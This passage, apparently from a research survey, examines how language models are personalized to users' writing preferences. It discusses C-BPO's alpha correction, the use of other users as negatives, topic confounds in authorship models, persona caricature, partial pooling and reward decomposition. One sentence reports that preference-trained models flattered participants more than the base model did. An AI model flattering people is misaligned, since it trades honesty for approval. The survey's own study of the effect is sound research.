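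This happens because the subtraction removes answers in the same proportions as the target user picks them. Out of 100 picks by other users, it removes ten plain answers, five joking ones and about two rambling ones. The other 70 plain answers remain as negatives, although the target user might like all of them. In the theory, $\alpha$ is the share of the others' picks that could have come from the user's own mix of choices, which could be much smaller than the share the user would like.

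### Why the data don't determine $\alpha$

Each value of $\alpha$ in the table fits the other users' picks perfectly, so more data would not show which value is right. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that if one value of $\alpha$ fits, so does any smaller one, because we can always count some of the hidden positives as negatives instead.

The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines as the condition that the true negatives are not a mixture containing the positives. Under this assumption, $\alpha$ is the largest value that fits, which is 1/6 in the running example. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this kind of choice as making the two groups as different as possible. That may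 be reasonable for proteins that either do or don't belong in a database, but it is an odd assumption about people, whose tastes can differ and still overlap.

Garg and colleagues' method estimates $\alpha$ from the examples that a classifier most confidently identifies as positive. In the running example these are the jokes, which make up 5% of the others' picks and 30% of the user's, so the estimate is 5/30, or 1/6.

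Ma and colleagues adapt a different method, from Elkan and Noto. They train a separate classifier on embeddings to tell the user's texts from other people's. They then estimate $\alpha$ by dividing the classifier's average output on other people's texts by its average output on held-out texts from the user. In the running example, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of picks has averages of 0.446 and 0.554, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.80, almost five times the largest possible value.

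With an ideal classifier, this overestimate occurs whenever $r$ varies across the user's choices. The estimate is a weighted average of $r$ over those choices, while the largest possible $\alpha$ is the smallest $r$. Garg and colleagues make the related point that Elkan and Noto's method requires positives and negatives that never overlap. The estimate also depends on how much data the classifier is given, even when nobody's tastes change. With ten of the others' picks for each of the user's, it falls from 0.80 to 0.52.

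Elkan and Noto warned that the share of positives can't be identified when the positives and the unlabeled examples come from separate samples, as they do in C-BPO.

With an $\alpha$ of 0.80, the purified negatives would be 160% plain, −95% joking and 35% rambling. No real set of answers can have these proportions, and the formula no longer gives a score for jokes. The clamp, the reference point and when training stops then determine what the model learns.

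The estimate can still be a useful setting. With an ideal classifier and equal amounts of data, it is 0 for people with nothing in common and 1 for people with identical habits. Ma and colleagues call it a heuristic, and in their test with randomly chosen other users it came close to the value that worked best. This supports treating $\alpha$ as a setting to tune, but not as a measurement of how many presumed negatives are false.

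### What else could explain the gains

One likely explanation is the extra weight C-BPO puts on the user's own texts. In BCO, the upward push on one of these texts fades as its score rises. In C-BPO, the push stays at or above a certain level while the clamp is inactive. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the two loss terms for the user's texts add up to $-s$. Minimizing $-s$ raises the probability of those texts, as ordinary fine-tuning does. C-BPO is therefore partly ordinary fine-tuning, which beat KTO and BCO on ROUGE-1 for every task.

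The correction also makes the whole push larger at the start of training, by a factor of five if $\alpha$ is 0.8. The increase may have a limited effect, because common training algorithms such as AdamW adjust their step size and largely cancel a constant factor.

The clamp could have a similar effect to the extra weight. When the estimated loss on negatives falls to zero, only the user's texts affect the training. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, all the user's texts score $s$, and all the others score $-s$. The clamp then takes effect when $s$ reaches about 0.16. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, this requires only a fivefold rise in the probability of a whole text, or less than 1% per word for a text of 200 words. With a high $\alpha$, the negatives might therefore have no effect for much of C-BPO's training.

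KTO and BCO may also have trained too little. Ma and colleagues trained them and C-BPO with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate on the longer tasks and a tenth of it on the shorter ones. If training stops early, a correction that strengthens the signal helps even if it doesn't change the ranking. But too little training can't explain why KTO and BCO fell below their starting model on headlines and titles, and more training might have made them worse. Jin and colleagues warn that preference training can lower its loss while the personalized drafts get worse, particularly when the preferences come from noisy comparisons between users.

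### Similar and dissimilar users as negatives

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the choice of other users matters. They used embeddings to find the texts most similar to the target user's and the least similar, and compared both with a random selection. KTO and BCO did much worse with similar texts than with random ones, and even with dissimilar texts they did worse than plain fine-tuning. C-BPO did well in all three cases, and best with dissimilar texts. The best $\alpha$ was higher for similar texts than for dissimilar ones.

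They take this as evidence that $\alpha$ corrects for preference overlap. A slightly different explanation comes from the reference model. Training multiplies the reference model's output probabilities by the density ratio, at least if $\beta$ is 1 and training reaches its ideal result. So if the reference model writes like people in general, the negatives should come from people in general too. The table shows the running example with negatives drawn instead from the similar users introduced earlier, who pick plain answers 65% of the time, joking ones 25% and rambling ones 10%.

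| Trained model's answers | Plain | Joking | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users as negatives, $\alpha$ = 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| General users as negatives, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Similar users as negatives, $\alpha$ = 0 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Similar users as negatives, $\alpha$ = 0.8 | 56% | 30% | 15% |

Without a correction, similar users make poor negatives because the contrast with them is too weak. The model stays close to the general users' habits and jokes 6% of the time, while the target user jokes 30% of the time. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 strengthens the contrast and brings the model close to the target user.

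This case also fits the theory best, because the similar users' picks are very nearly a mixture of 80% the target user's picks and 20% general users' picks. The correction makes sense if a developer knows that the other users include many people like the target user. But when the negatives come from general users, the contrast is already strong enough, and even a small correction makes the model joke too much.

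In real training, texts with distant embeddings may differ mainly in topic, so the experiment may partly have measured the effect of topic.

In their last check, Ma and colleagues measured forgetting directly. They tuned a model on a group of similar users, picked one at random as the target, and trained the model further for that person. They then measured how the probabilities of the words in the other users' texts had changed. BCO lowered them significantly, while C-BPO kept them higher and more stable. This is good evidence that C-BPO does less damage than BCO to the group's way of writing. It doesn't show that C-BPO protects shared habits in particular, since a method that gave less weight to all the negatives would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, one could add ordinary fine-tuning on the user's texts to BCO, with about the same extra weight, and see whether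 C-BPO still does better.

### Answers to different prompts

The calculations so far assume that everyone answers the same prompts. But in C-BPO, each text comes with the prompt its author was answering, so training seldom compares two answers to the same prompt. The model can eliminate much of the loss by making the user's texts more likely after the user's prompts and other people's texts less likely after theirs, without learning which of two answers the user would prefer.

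Jung and colleagues found that training on good and bad answers to different prompts can make a model worse, even when all the labels are correct. They trained a small model mostly on good answers to chat prompts and bad answers to standard language tasks. When only a quarter of the data had good and bad answers to the same prompts, KTO and BCO without reweighting made the model worse at the standard tasks. BCO with reweighting, which gives more weight to bad answers whose prompts resemble those of the good answers, still improved it. In another experiment, reweighting raised the model's win rate from 13.75% to 16.16%.

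The BCO formula in Ma and colleagues' paper leaves out this reweighting. Differences between prompts could therefore explain some of the poor results for KTO and BCO that Ma and colleagues attribute to preference overlap.

A more direct solution is to use negatives that answer the user's own prompts, as Bu and colleagues do with machine-written drafts. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) also do this in *CARD* because they think random negatives mix up topic and style. They sort users into groups with similar histories and tune a model for each group. They then pair each text a user wrote with the group model's answer to the same prompt, and learn a short list of numbers that adjusts the group model's word choices for that user.

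On headlines, the full method scored 0.218 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.148 without the personal adjustment. This comparison doesn't show how much matching the prompts helped, because removing the adjustment removes everything the method learned from the matched pairs.

Matching the prompts helps separate style from topic, but it doesn't remove shared tastes from the negatives, since the group model's answers contain them too. Song and colleagues' loss also compares the personalized model's probabilities directly, not relative to a reference model. If the data were unlimited, the model were fully flexible and the group wrote like the other users in the running example, the trained model would produce answers in proportion to the density ratio, so it would joke 81% of the time. A short list of numbers can't change a real model that much. Even so, Song and colleagues found that a moderate adjustment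 worked best and that stronger ones sharply lowered the scores, because the user's style began to overwhelm the content.

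## How is a difference mistaken for a preference?

A real difference between people isn't always a preference, so a problem would remain even if a correction fully removed shared tastes from the negatives. A lawyer may write more caveats than other people because clients expect them, but may be glad to leave them out of a dinner invitation. Comparing the lawyer with random users would correctly show that the lawyer writes a lot of caveats, and the assistant would then add them to the invitation.

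### Five other explanations

At least five things besides taste can make one person's texts differ from everyone else's.

| Cause | Example | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or job | A lawyer's emails are full of caveats | The lawyer's messages to friends, or other lawyers' emails |
| Available options | An office worker ends every email with "Kind regards" because the email program adds it | Colleagues who use the same program |
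| Skill | Someone writes short, simple sentences in their second language | Their writing in their first language |
| Habit | Someone types "didnt" without an apostrophe | Their own choice between drafts with and without it |
| Chance | Three of someone's 20 emails happen to contain a joke | More of their emails |

A random sample of other users wouldn't expose any of these causes. Texts from people who have the same job or use the same software can help, but only with the first two.

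Comparing lawyers with other lawyers can hide a preference, even when it is otherwise a good comparison, because some people become lawyers partly because they like careful, qualified sentences. Their messages to friends are a better test, since if they add caveats there too, the job is less likely to be the reason they do it.

Mistaking a lack of skill for a preference is particularly unfortunate, because someone who struggles to write long sentences in English may want an assistant for that reason. An assistant that copied their short sentences would match their past texts well but be of little use to them.

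Habit is the hardest cause to detect. The missing apostrophe appears in the writer's texts on every topic and throughout a long history, so it looks exactly like a stable preference. The writer may like the casual look or may hope the assistant will fix it, and we can't tell which from their past texts.

Chance matters most when the user's history is short. Suppose every email has a 5% chance of containing a joke, whoever writes it. If the system has 20 of the user's emails, there is a 7.5% chance that at least three contain a joke, which would make the user seem to joke at least three times as often as other people. A system that checks 50 habits, each this common, will find, on average, nearly four false differences of this size in a user who is average in all of them. With 200 emails, the chance of a threefold error on any one habit is less than one in a million.

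Some personalization methods use very little text at a time. The DPL method from *Measuring What Makes You Unique* compares eight of the user's reviews with four other people's reviews of each item. If a quirk appears in 5% of everyone's reviews, it has a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in eight random reviews, and a language model might describe it as a trait of the user.

A statistical test can remove many of these chance differences. To find words that distinguish two sets of texts, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) uses a test that accounts for how common each word is in related texts, so a few uses of a rare word count for less. It keeps only words that pass a standard significance threshold. Even then, if 1,000 words don't really differ between the two sets, about 25 will pass as typical of the first set by chance.

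### When topic passes for style

Researchers who study authorship often train a model to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author and different embeddings to texts by different authors, hoping it will learn style. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) tested how much such a model relies on topic rather than style to tell writers apart.

They used posts from 100 Reddit communities. Each training example had two posts by one author and one post by someone else. They made three sets of 210,000 examples, which differed only in where the other person's post came from. In one set it came from anywhere in the sample, in another from the same community as the author's first post, and in the third from the same conversation. They trained models on each set and tested each model on all three kinds of example.

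Each score below is the chance that a model rates two posts by the same author as more similar than two posts by different authors. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Source of the other person's posts in training | Tested on posts from anywhere | Tested within a community | Tested within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
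| Same community | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The model trained on posts from anywhere has the best score in the table, but it loses nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing when both people are in the same conversation. The model trained within conversations scored 0.69 on the same test, so the posts contained other clues to the author.

The imbalance in the training data explains the drop. Two posts by the same author came from the same community 56% of the time, while a post by a randomly chosen other author came from that community only about 1% of the time. A model could therefore do well just by checking whether two posts were on the same topic.

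A personal history has the same imbalance if the negatives are random texts by other users, because people keep writing about their own subjects. The imbalance could also affect C-BPO's estimate of $\alpha$, which comes from a classifier that separates the user's texts from other people's. If the classifier can separate them by topic, it will produce a low $\alpha$ even when everyone has the same taste in writing.

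Wegmann and colleagues also tested whether the models matched sentences by style or by content. Given an informal sentence, for example, a model had to choose between another informal sentence about something else, which was the correct answer, and a formal version of the same sentence. Without authorship training, the model was right 5% of the time. The best training setup raised this to 24% with posts from anywhere and 42% with posts from the same conversation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so even the best model usually chose the sentence with the same content. The test is hard because the wrong answer often shares many words with the original.

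Some differences unrelated to style remain after controlling for topic. If one person in a conversation writes "my husband" and another writes "my wife", a model can tell them apart by a fact about their lives.

The differences that remain after the control may not reflect taste either. When Wegmann and colleagues grouped posts by their best model's embeddings, the groups differed in details such as missing final punctuation, a lowercase "i", and "didnt" in place of "didn't". In one group, 90% of posts used curly apostrophes, and practically none did in the others. A phone or word processor usually determines which apostrophe appears, so the model had probably learned something about people's devices. These details were the easiest to spot by eye, and the model may have learned subtler features too.

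Later researchers have tried to correct for topic during training instead of choosing the examples more carefully. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes one method that adjusts the similarity between two texts based on how many distinctive words they share, and another that reweights each word based on how closely it is tied to a topic. When many people have written about the same item, it is simpler to compare those texts, as DPL does.

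### Judging people by what sets them apart

People make a similar mistake when they judge groups. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues propose in *Stereotypes* (2016) that we overestimate how common a trait is in a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. They build on the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness, which they define as the same density ratio, with the trait's share in the group divided by its share in the comparison group.

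One version of their model makes the judged share of trait $y$ in group $G$, compared with group $C$, proportional to

$$p_G(y)\left(\frac{p_G(y)}{p_C(y)}\right)^{\theta}$$

Here $p_G$ and $p_C$ are the true shares, and $\theta$ sets how strongly the comparison distorts the judgment. When $\theta$ is 0, people judge accurately. The formula has the same form as the one for a language model that starts from the target user's own habits and then trains on the contrast. With $\theta$ at 1, someone judging the user in the running example would think the user jokes 78% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

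The main example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17% of the state's population is over 65, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, so that group comes to mind first.

Such stereotypes contain some truth. Florida, for example, does have more elderly people than average. In many cases the model predicts that people get the direction of a difference right but exaggerate its size. Bordalo and colleagues find this pattern in surveys of what Americans think Democrats and Republicans believe. The evidence on race and gender is more mixed, and many studies find that people's beliefs are roughly accurate.

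The model also predicts when the most distinctive trait will be a poor guide. If two groups have the same most common trait, it can't be the most distinctive trait of both, because a trait that is more common in one group is less common in the other. So for at least one group, the first trait that comes to mind will be a less typical one. In the running example, this happens to both sides. Everyone picks plain answers most often, but the target user's most distinctive choice is joking and the other users' is rambling. If the two sides had opposite tastes, the most distinctive choice would also be the most common one, and the contrast would describe each side fairly accurately.

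This is consistent with the earlier finding that comparing a person with similar people exaggerates less, because the density ratios are closer to one. Even then, a minority taste can have the highest ratio.

To test whether the comparison group causes the distortion, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in colored T-shirts. In one version, 13 children of each sex wore purple and 12 wore green. The other version was the same except that the boys' 12 green shirts were blue, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. The colors varied between participants, so the result couldn't depend on green being especially memorable.

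Participants looked at the picture for 15 seconds, answered a few unrelated questions, and then said which color was most common in each group. 35% wrongly chose the less common color when the groups matched, compared with 46% when that color was distinctive of the group. Participants also estimated how many shirts of each color they had seen. There was actually one more purple shirt, but they estimated 0.54 more when the groups matched and 0.72 fewer when the groups differed.

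So changing only the boys' shirts changed what people believed about the girls. The effect was moderate, given that the colors were almost equally common and that the distinctive color didn't appear in the other group. Results went in the predicted direction in five of six samples with designs like this one.

A language model asked to compare people may not make the same error as a person with 15 seconds to look at a picture. But a method that scores answers by the density ratio has the error built in, no matter how good its memory is.

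### Caricature in simulated people

There is some direct evidence that language models exaggerate when they write as a particular kind of person. Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates its subject's distinctive features. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as "a Hispanic person" or "an 80-year-old", with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic.

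They first checked whether a classifier could tell a persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person". It did better than chance for every persona. This is not a fault in itself, because people's views do differ on some topics.

They then measured exaggeration. For each persona, they had the model write about a topic as a "person", and write as the persona without a given topic. The words that distinguished these two sets of texts defined a scale from the topic to the persona. If $c$ is the average position of a set of texts on that scale, the score is

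$$\frac{c(\text{persona on topic}) - c(\text{person on topic})}{c(\text{persona, no topic}) - c(\text{person on topic})}$$

A score of 0 means the persona's comments keep to the topic as closely as an ordinary person's do, and a score of 1 means they are as full of the persona's typical language as comments with no topic. In one example, a simulated nonbinary person given the topic of computers and electronics wrote mostly about identity.

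In the forum test, the average score was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health or relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones. When Cheng and colleagues tried health topics at five levels of detail, the score fell as the topics became more specific.

The score compares the model's texts with one another, not with what real people write. It therefore measures how far the persona crowds out the topic, but not how much more often a simulated conservative mentions politics than a real one would. It also misses some stereotypes. The simulated woman had a low score, although one of her comments was about how satisfied she was with her new vacuum cleaner.

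The study also looked at groups and used an old model. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people with language models, repeated the forum test, but it did so to check its own software and used the even older GPT-3.5-turbo.

Newer studies of personalized writing didn't use this measure, but two of them found related problems. Yazan and colleagues saw an exaggerated tone in their tests, and Song and colleagues found that strong adjustments did harm.

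If Cheng and colleagues' result about specific topics also holds for writing assistants, ordinary requests may be fairly safe from caricature. "Decline Thursday's dinner" leaves less room for it than "write something about health". The risk should be greater when a request is vague and the prompt contains little except a list of ways the user is unusual.

### Do people want to be different?

The papers on the two difference-based methods for writing reviews, DPL and DEP, cite psychology to justify comparing people. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* argues that differences make people unique and that their uniqueness shapes their preferences. Qiu and colleagues repeat the argument for DEP. Both papers cite work by the psychologists Snyder and Fromkin, and an experimental paper on consumers by Irmak, Vallen and Sen.

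*Where Consumers Diverge From Others* (Berger and Heath, 2007) summarizes Snyder and Fromkin's research on the desire to be different. People feel uncomfortable when they seem too similar to others, and then look for ways to stand out. This need is stronger in some people and in some situations. It explains why a person might choose an unusual option, but it doesn't imply that everything unusual about a person is something they want.

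*You Like What I Like, but I Don't Like What You Like* (Irmak, Vallen and Sen, 2010) examined two ways people connect their own tastes with other people's. In projection, people use their own opinion of a product to guess what others think. In introjection, they use their guess about others to work out their own opinion. The experimenters varied whether people gave their own opinion or their guess first.

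People projected whether or not they had a strong need to be unique. Those with a strong need were less likely to introject, or rely on other people's tastes when forming their own. But they became more willing to do so after thinking about how they differed from others, which seems to have satisfied their need for uniqueness. This result is about how some people form opinions, and it doesn't support the general claim that differences between people reveal their preferences.

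The wish to differ also depends on what people are choosing. Berger and Heath asked 51 students to choose among three options for each of 19 kinds of product. The students knew only that 65% of their fellow students had one option, 25% had another and 10% had the third. The share who chose the rarest option was 67% for a favorite CD, 27% for hairstyles, 10% for power tools and 6% for dish soap.

They then ran the same task with 201 people from across the United States. Separate groups rated how much each kind of product expresses a person's identity or helps others judge it. People chose the rarest option 31% of the time for products closely tied to identity and 16% of the time for the rest. So even when a product was closely tied to identity, people usually chose one of the two more popular options.

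Participants knew only how popular the options were, so some may have taken popularity as a sign of quality. Berger and Heath therefore ran another study with familiar products, such as well-known car brands. In areas tied to identity, people gave up options they had previously chosen when they learned that most others liked them too.

This is the best psychological support for treating other people's choices as negative examples. If someone drops a band because everyone now listens to it, the other listeners are evidence against recommending it. But this only holds when the person knows what others are choosing. A blogger who opens with an anecdote seldom knows how many other bloggers do the same. How someone declines a meeting by email may also be more like their choice of dish soap than their favorite CD, in that they don't use it to set themselves apart.

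Berger and Heath also argue that people want to share tastes with their own group and differ from outsiders, and that nobody wants to be the only person with a given taste. If so, a choice's popularity among the user's friends should count in its favor, even when its popularity among outsiders counts against it. A method that compares the user with a random sample of other users counts both against the choice.

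### When a distinctive trait is the most useful fact

Defenders of difference-based methods have a good reply that doesn't depend on this psychology. A language model can already write the way most people do, so it gains little from data showing that a user opens emails with a greeting. Once the draft meets the standards everyone shares, the most useful information is how this user departs from them.

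The running example supports this. Suppose a model writes like the other users, with 80% plain answers, 5% joking and 15% rambling, and we can tell it only one thing about the target user. If we tell it that the user picks joking answers 30% of the time, and it keeps the ratio between the other two kinds the same, it will produce 59% plain, 30% joking and 11% rambling answers, which is almost exactly the user's own mix of 60%, 30% and 10%. If we instead tell it that the user picks plain answers 60% of the time, it will produce 60% plain, 10% joking and 30% rambling. The fact about plain answers, the user's favorite kind, is much less useful, although it describes twice as many of their picks.

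The density ratio is therefore a good way to choose which facts to give the model, but each fact should be stated as the user's own rate, such as "jokes in 30% of answers", so that the model has a frequency to match. Given "jokes six times as often as other people", the model may exaggerate unless it is also given how often other people joke.

DPL and DEP partly follow this approach, since both use the user's own reviews as well as the differences. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* justifies using the reviews on the grounds that differences can't capture every preference.

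But the reply still depends on the distinctive trait being a preference. If all the user's jokes were in messages to one old friend, the same fact would lead the assistant to joke in 30% of the user's letters to the bank. The model's defaults can't correct this mistake, because the system has instructed the model to override them for this trait. A system should therefore check its most distinctive findings first, starting with whether the trait appears in more than one kind of task.

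## Do other people serve better as a starting point than as a contrast?

A system needs data to check whether a trait appears in several kinds of task, and many users have supplied only a few texts or choices. Until it has enough, the system can assume that the user is like other people and revise that assumption as the user's own choices come in. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it falls between giving everyone the same estimate and estimating each person's preferences separately.

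Whether other people serve better as a starting point than as negatives depends mostly on how much people's tastes overlap. Recent measurements suggest that they overlap a lot.

### Moving from the average towards the person

Suppose that people choose short answers over long ones 30% of the time, and that the system gives this average the weight of 10 observations. It then behaves as if it had already watched the target user make ten choices, three of them short. If the user makes $n$ real choices and $x$ of them are short, the estimate is

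$$\frac{3 + x}{10 + n}$$

A user who chose the short answer 4 times in 5 gets an estimate of 7/15, or 47%. One who chose it 40 times in 50 gets 43/60, or 72%. Both chose short answers 80% of the time, but the second user's estimate moves five sixths of the way from 30% to 80%, and the first user's only one third, because there is ten times as much evidence about the second user.

Treating other people's choices as negatives gives the same result for both users, whether they have made five choices or fifty. The density ratio is 2.7 for short answers (80% ÷ 30%) and 0.29 for long ones (20% ÷ 70%). Training on pairs would turn these ratios into a preference for short answers of more than nine to one, although each user chose short answers only four times as often as long ones. Partial pooling gives a preference for short answers of 2.5 to one after 50 choices, but still slightly favours long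 answers after five.

The two approaches also give different results for people who are nearly average. If a user chose the short answer 2 times in 5, partial pooling estimates a 33% chance that they will choose short, so the system keeps writing long answers. The contrast favours short answers by about 1.6 to one because the user's rate of 40% is higher than the population's 30%, even though both choose long answers more often.

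However, partial pooling adapts slowly to unusual people. A user who prefers short answers by four to one has to make about seven choices before the estimate passes 50%, while the contrast would usually get the direction of the preference right from the start.

### Learning how people vary

The more people differ, the less weight the average should get. In the usual model, where individual rates follow a beta distribution, an average of 30% with a weight of 10 means that people's rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation were just under 5 points, the right weight would be about 100, and the user who made 4 short choices out of 5 would get an estimate of 32%. If it were 32 points, the right weight would be 1, and the same user would get an estimate of 72%. A developer can estimate the standard deviation from many users' records.

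The way preferences vary across the population also matters. Suppose that one sixth of people choose short answers 80% of the time and everyone else chooses them 20% of the time. The average is still 30%. But if a user chose short answers 4 times out of 5, that record is 64 times as likely to come from someone in the smaller group, so there is a 93% chance that the user belongs to it. The estimate becomes 76% instead of 47%. Other people's data can therefore describe opposing tastes without treating anyone's choices as negative examples.

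*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* tests this idea on a simulated tutor. A language model played students with written preference profiles, each of whom asked 24 questions. For every question, the tutor showed two answers, written in two of six teaching styles, and recorded which one the student chose. The paper's method, CODuel, starts its estimate of each new student's preferences from a distribution fitted to earlier students' choices.

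The scores below show how much each method reduced the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles. A method would score 100 only if it showed the student's two best styles for every question.

| What the method learns from | Eight new profiles | 350 combinations of traits | 350 combinations with added quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices pooled | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Each student's choices alone | 30 | 27 | 28 |
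| Each student's choices and the population average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Each student's choices and how students vary (CODuel) | 48 | 44 | 46 |

With only eight profiles, starting from the average did worse than learning about each student alone, probably because the average described few of them well. CODuel did best on all three groups. Its distribution can contain several clusters, but in a test on the students used for development, one broad cluster worked equally well as long as the method learned the cluster's spread. The pooled method also ignored the question, which may explain part of its low score.

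CODuel has a safeguard that would be useful elsewhere. It uses the population estimate only while that estimate predicts past students' choices better than learning about each student alone. In a simulation where users had no shared structure, CODuel without this safeguard had 13% more avoidable loss than learning about each user alone. With the safeguard, the two had about the same loss.

### Rewards built from shared parts

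Real preferences involve more than two options, so partial pooling needs a model that can score any answer. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, build on LoRe, or low-rank reward modeling, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. LoRe turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into an embedding $e(x,y)$, and learns a small set of scoring rules $V$ that all users share. User $u$ has a list of weights $w_u$ on those rules, and the reward is

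$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

For example, one rule might score brevity and another warmth. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would care mostly about brevity. The system estimates the rules from everyone's choices, so it has to learn only a few weights for each person.

LoRe's weights can't be negative, and they add up to one. They also mix shared and personal preferences. If everybody values accuracy, every user has a large weight on it, and it's hard to see what is particular to one person. Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition or RBD, splits the weights into a population part $\bar w$ and a personal deviation $\delta_u$:

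$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Training penalizes large deviations, so the estimate for a person with few recorded choices stays close to the population's. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent one person liking what another dislikes. The split also makes it easy to set every $\delta_u$ to zero and see whether the predictions get worse.

### Real preferences with little personal signal

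Eldagla and colleagues applied RBD to two collections of human preferences. One of them, PRISM, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or about controversial subjects. They rated answers from up to four language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The models had instructions to keep answers under 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less.

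Community Alignment is larger, with 15,000 participants from five countries. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, with a median of 225. For PRISM they used 1,029 people, with a median of only 15 test comparisons each.

On Community Alignment, RBD predicted about 67% of the choices it hadn't trained on, compared with 64% for a general reward model. But the whole improvement came from the population part. Setting the personal deviations to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. Weakening or removing the penalty on deviations didn't change this, and neither did looking only at people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons.

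The result was similar for new users. The population part alone was right 66.6% of the time for 60 people not involved in training. Adapting to five comparisons from each person lowered accuracy by 1.24 percentage points, to 65.4%. This drop could be chance, since it is about the size of the variation between runs, but adapting to 10, 25 or 50 comparisons didn't help either. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a related risk, that a reward model trained only on one user's past feedback may overfit and exaggerate their preferences.

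The population part transferred well between people in the same dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the preferences learned from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own model. The population part transferred poorly between datasets. Preferences learned from PRISM predicted 60% of Community Alignment choices correctly, which is worse than the general reward model. A starting estimate should therefore come from people doing similar tasks under similar conditions.

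Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in LoRe's released code, which put brackets and quotation marks around rejected answers but not chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Fixing the bug cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published results.

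### Would the method notice personal preferences?

RBD might have found no personal signal because it can't detect one. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known preferences, who all judged the same answers. The users disagreed on 37% of the pairs of answers. In one test, a single model for everyone was right 52% of the time, while models with each user's own weights were right 91% of the time.

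The personal advantage is how much better a user's own model predicts their choices than the model of another, randomly chosen user. It averaged 40 percentage points for the artificial users. On PRISM and Community Alignment it was about zero, so another user's model predicted a person's choices about as well as their own did.

They also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data by dividing people into two groups with opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM's few comparisons per person are therefore enough to detect a preference of that strength.

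But both tests used strong preferences that fit the method's assumptions. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still exist in the real data. RBD uses fixed embeddings from a general reward model, and these embeddings may have lost some of the details people disagree about. Even among the artificial users, RBD matched only about half to their own preferences rather than to someone else's.

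### Asking the same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues tested personalization on people instead of past choices. In 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants returned and talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The second was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices. The third had similar training but also learned a short embedding for each participant, using the method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. The fourth had information about the participant in its prompt.

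On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one, and the personalized model 5.8 points higher. Pooled preferences therefore account for about three quarters of the improvement. The 1.5-point difference between the pooled and personalized models was statistically significant, but their difference was not significant when participants ranked the four models. The model with personal information in its prompt did worse than the ordinary one, mostly because it wrote shorter answers.

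The pooled model may also have adapted slightly to individuals, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. Changing tastes probably don't explain the small personal gain, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 preference statement still described what they wanted.

A starting estimate can also include shared preferences that a developer might not want to encourage. Both trained models flattered people more than the ordinary one did, and participants gave higher ratings to flattering answers.

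Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models fairly well, but when it read a participant's real conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Results from simulated users, including CODuel's students, may therefore overstate or understate how well a method would adapt to real individuals.

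### Studies that find a personal gain

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, get better results from personal weights by tracking how uncertain they are. Their method, VRF, represents each user as a bell curve in a space of possible preferences. Every comparison $i$ gives an estimate with its own uncertainty $\sigma_i$, and the user's overall uncertainty $\sigma_u$ follows from

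$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

After nine equally informative comparisons, the uncertainty is therefore a third of what it was after one. The user's weights depend on how close this curve is to a set of preference types learned from the whole population. If the types that fit the user rank a pair of answers differently, VRF makes a less confident prediction and learns less from that pair.

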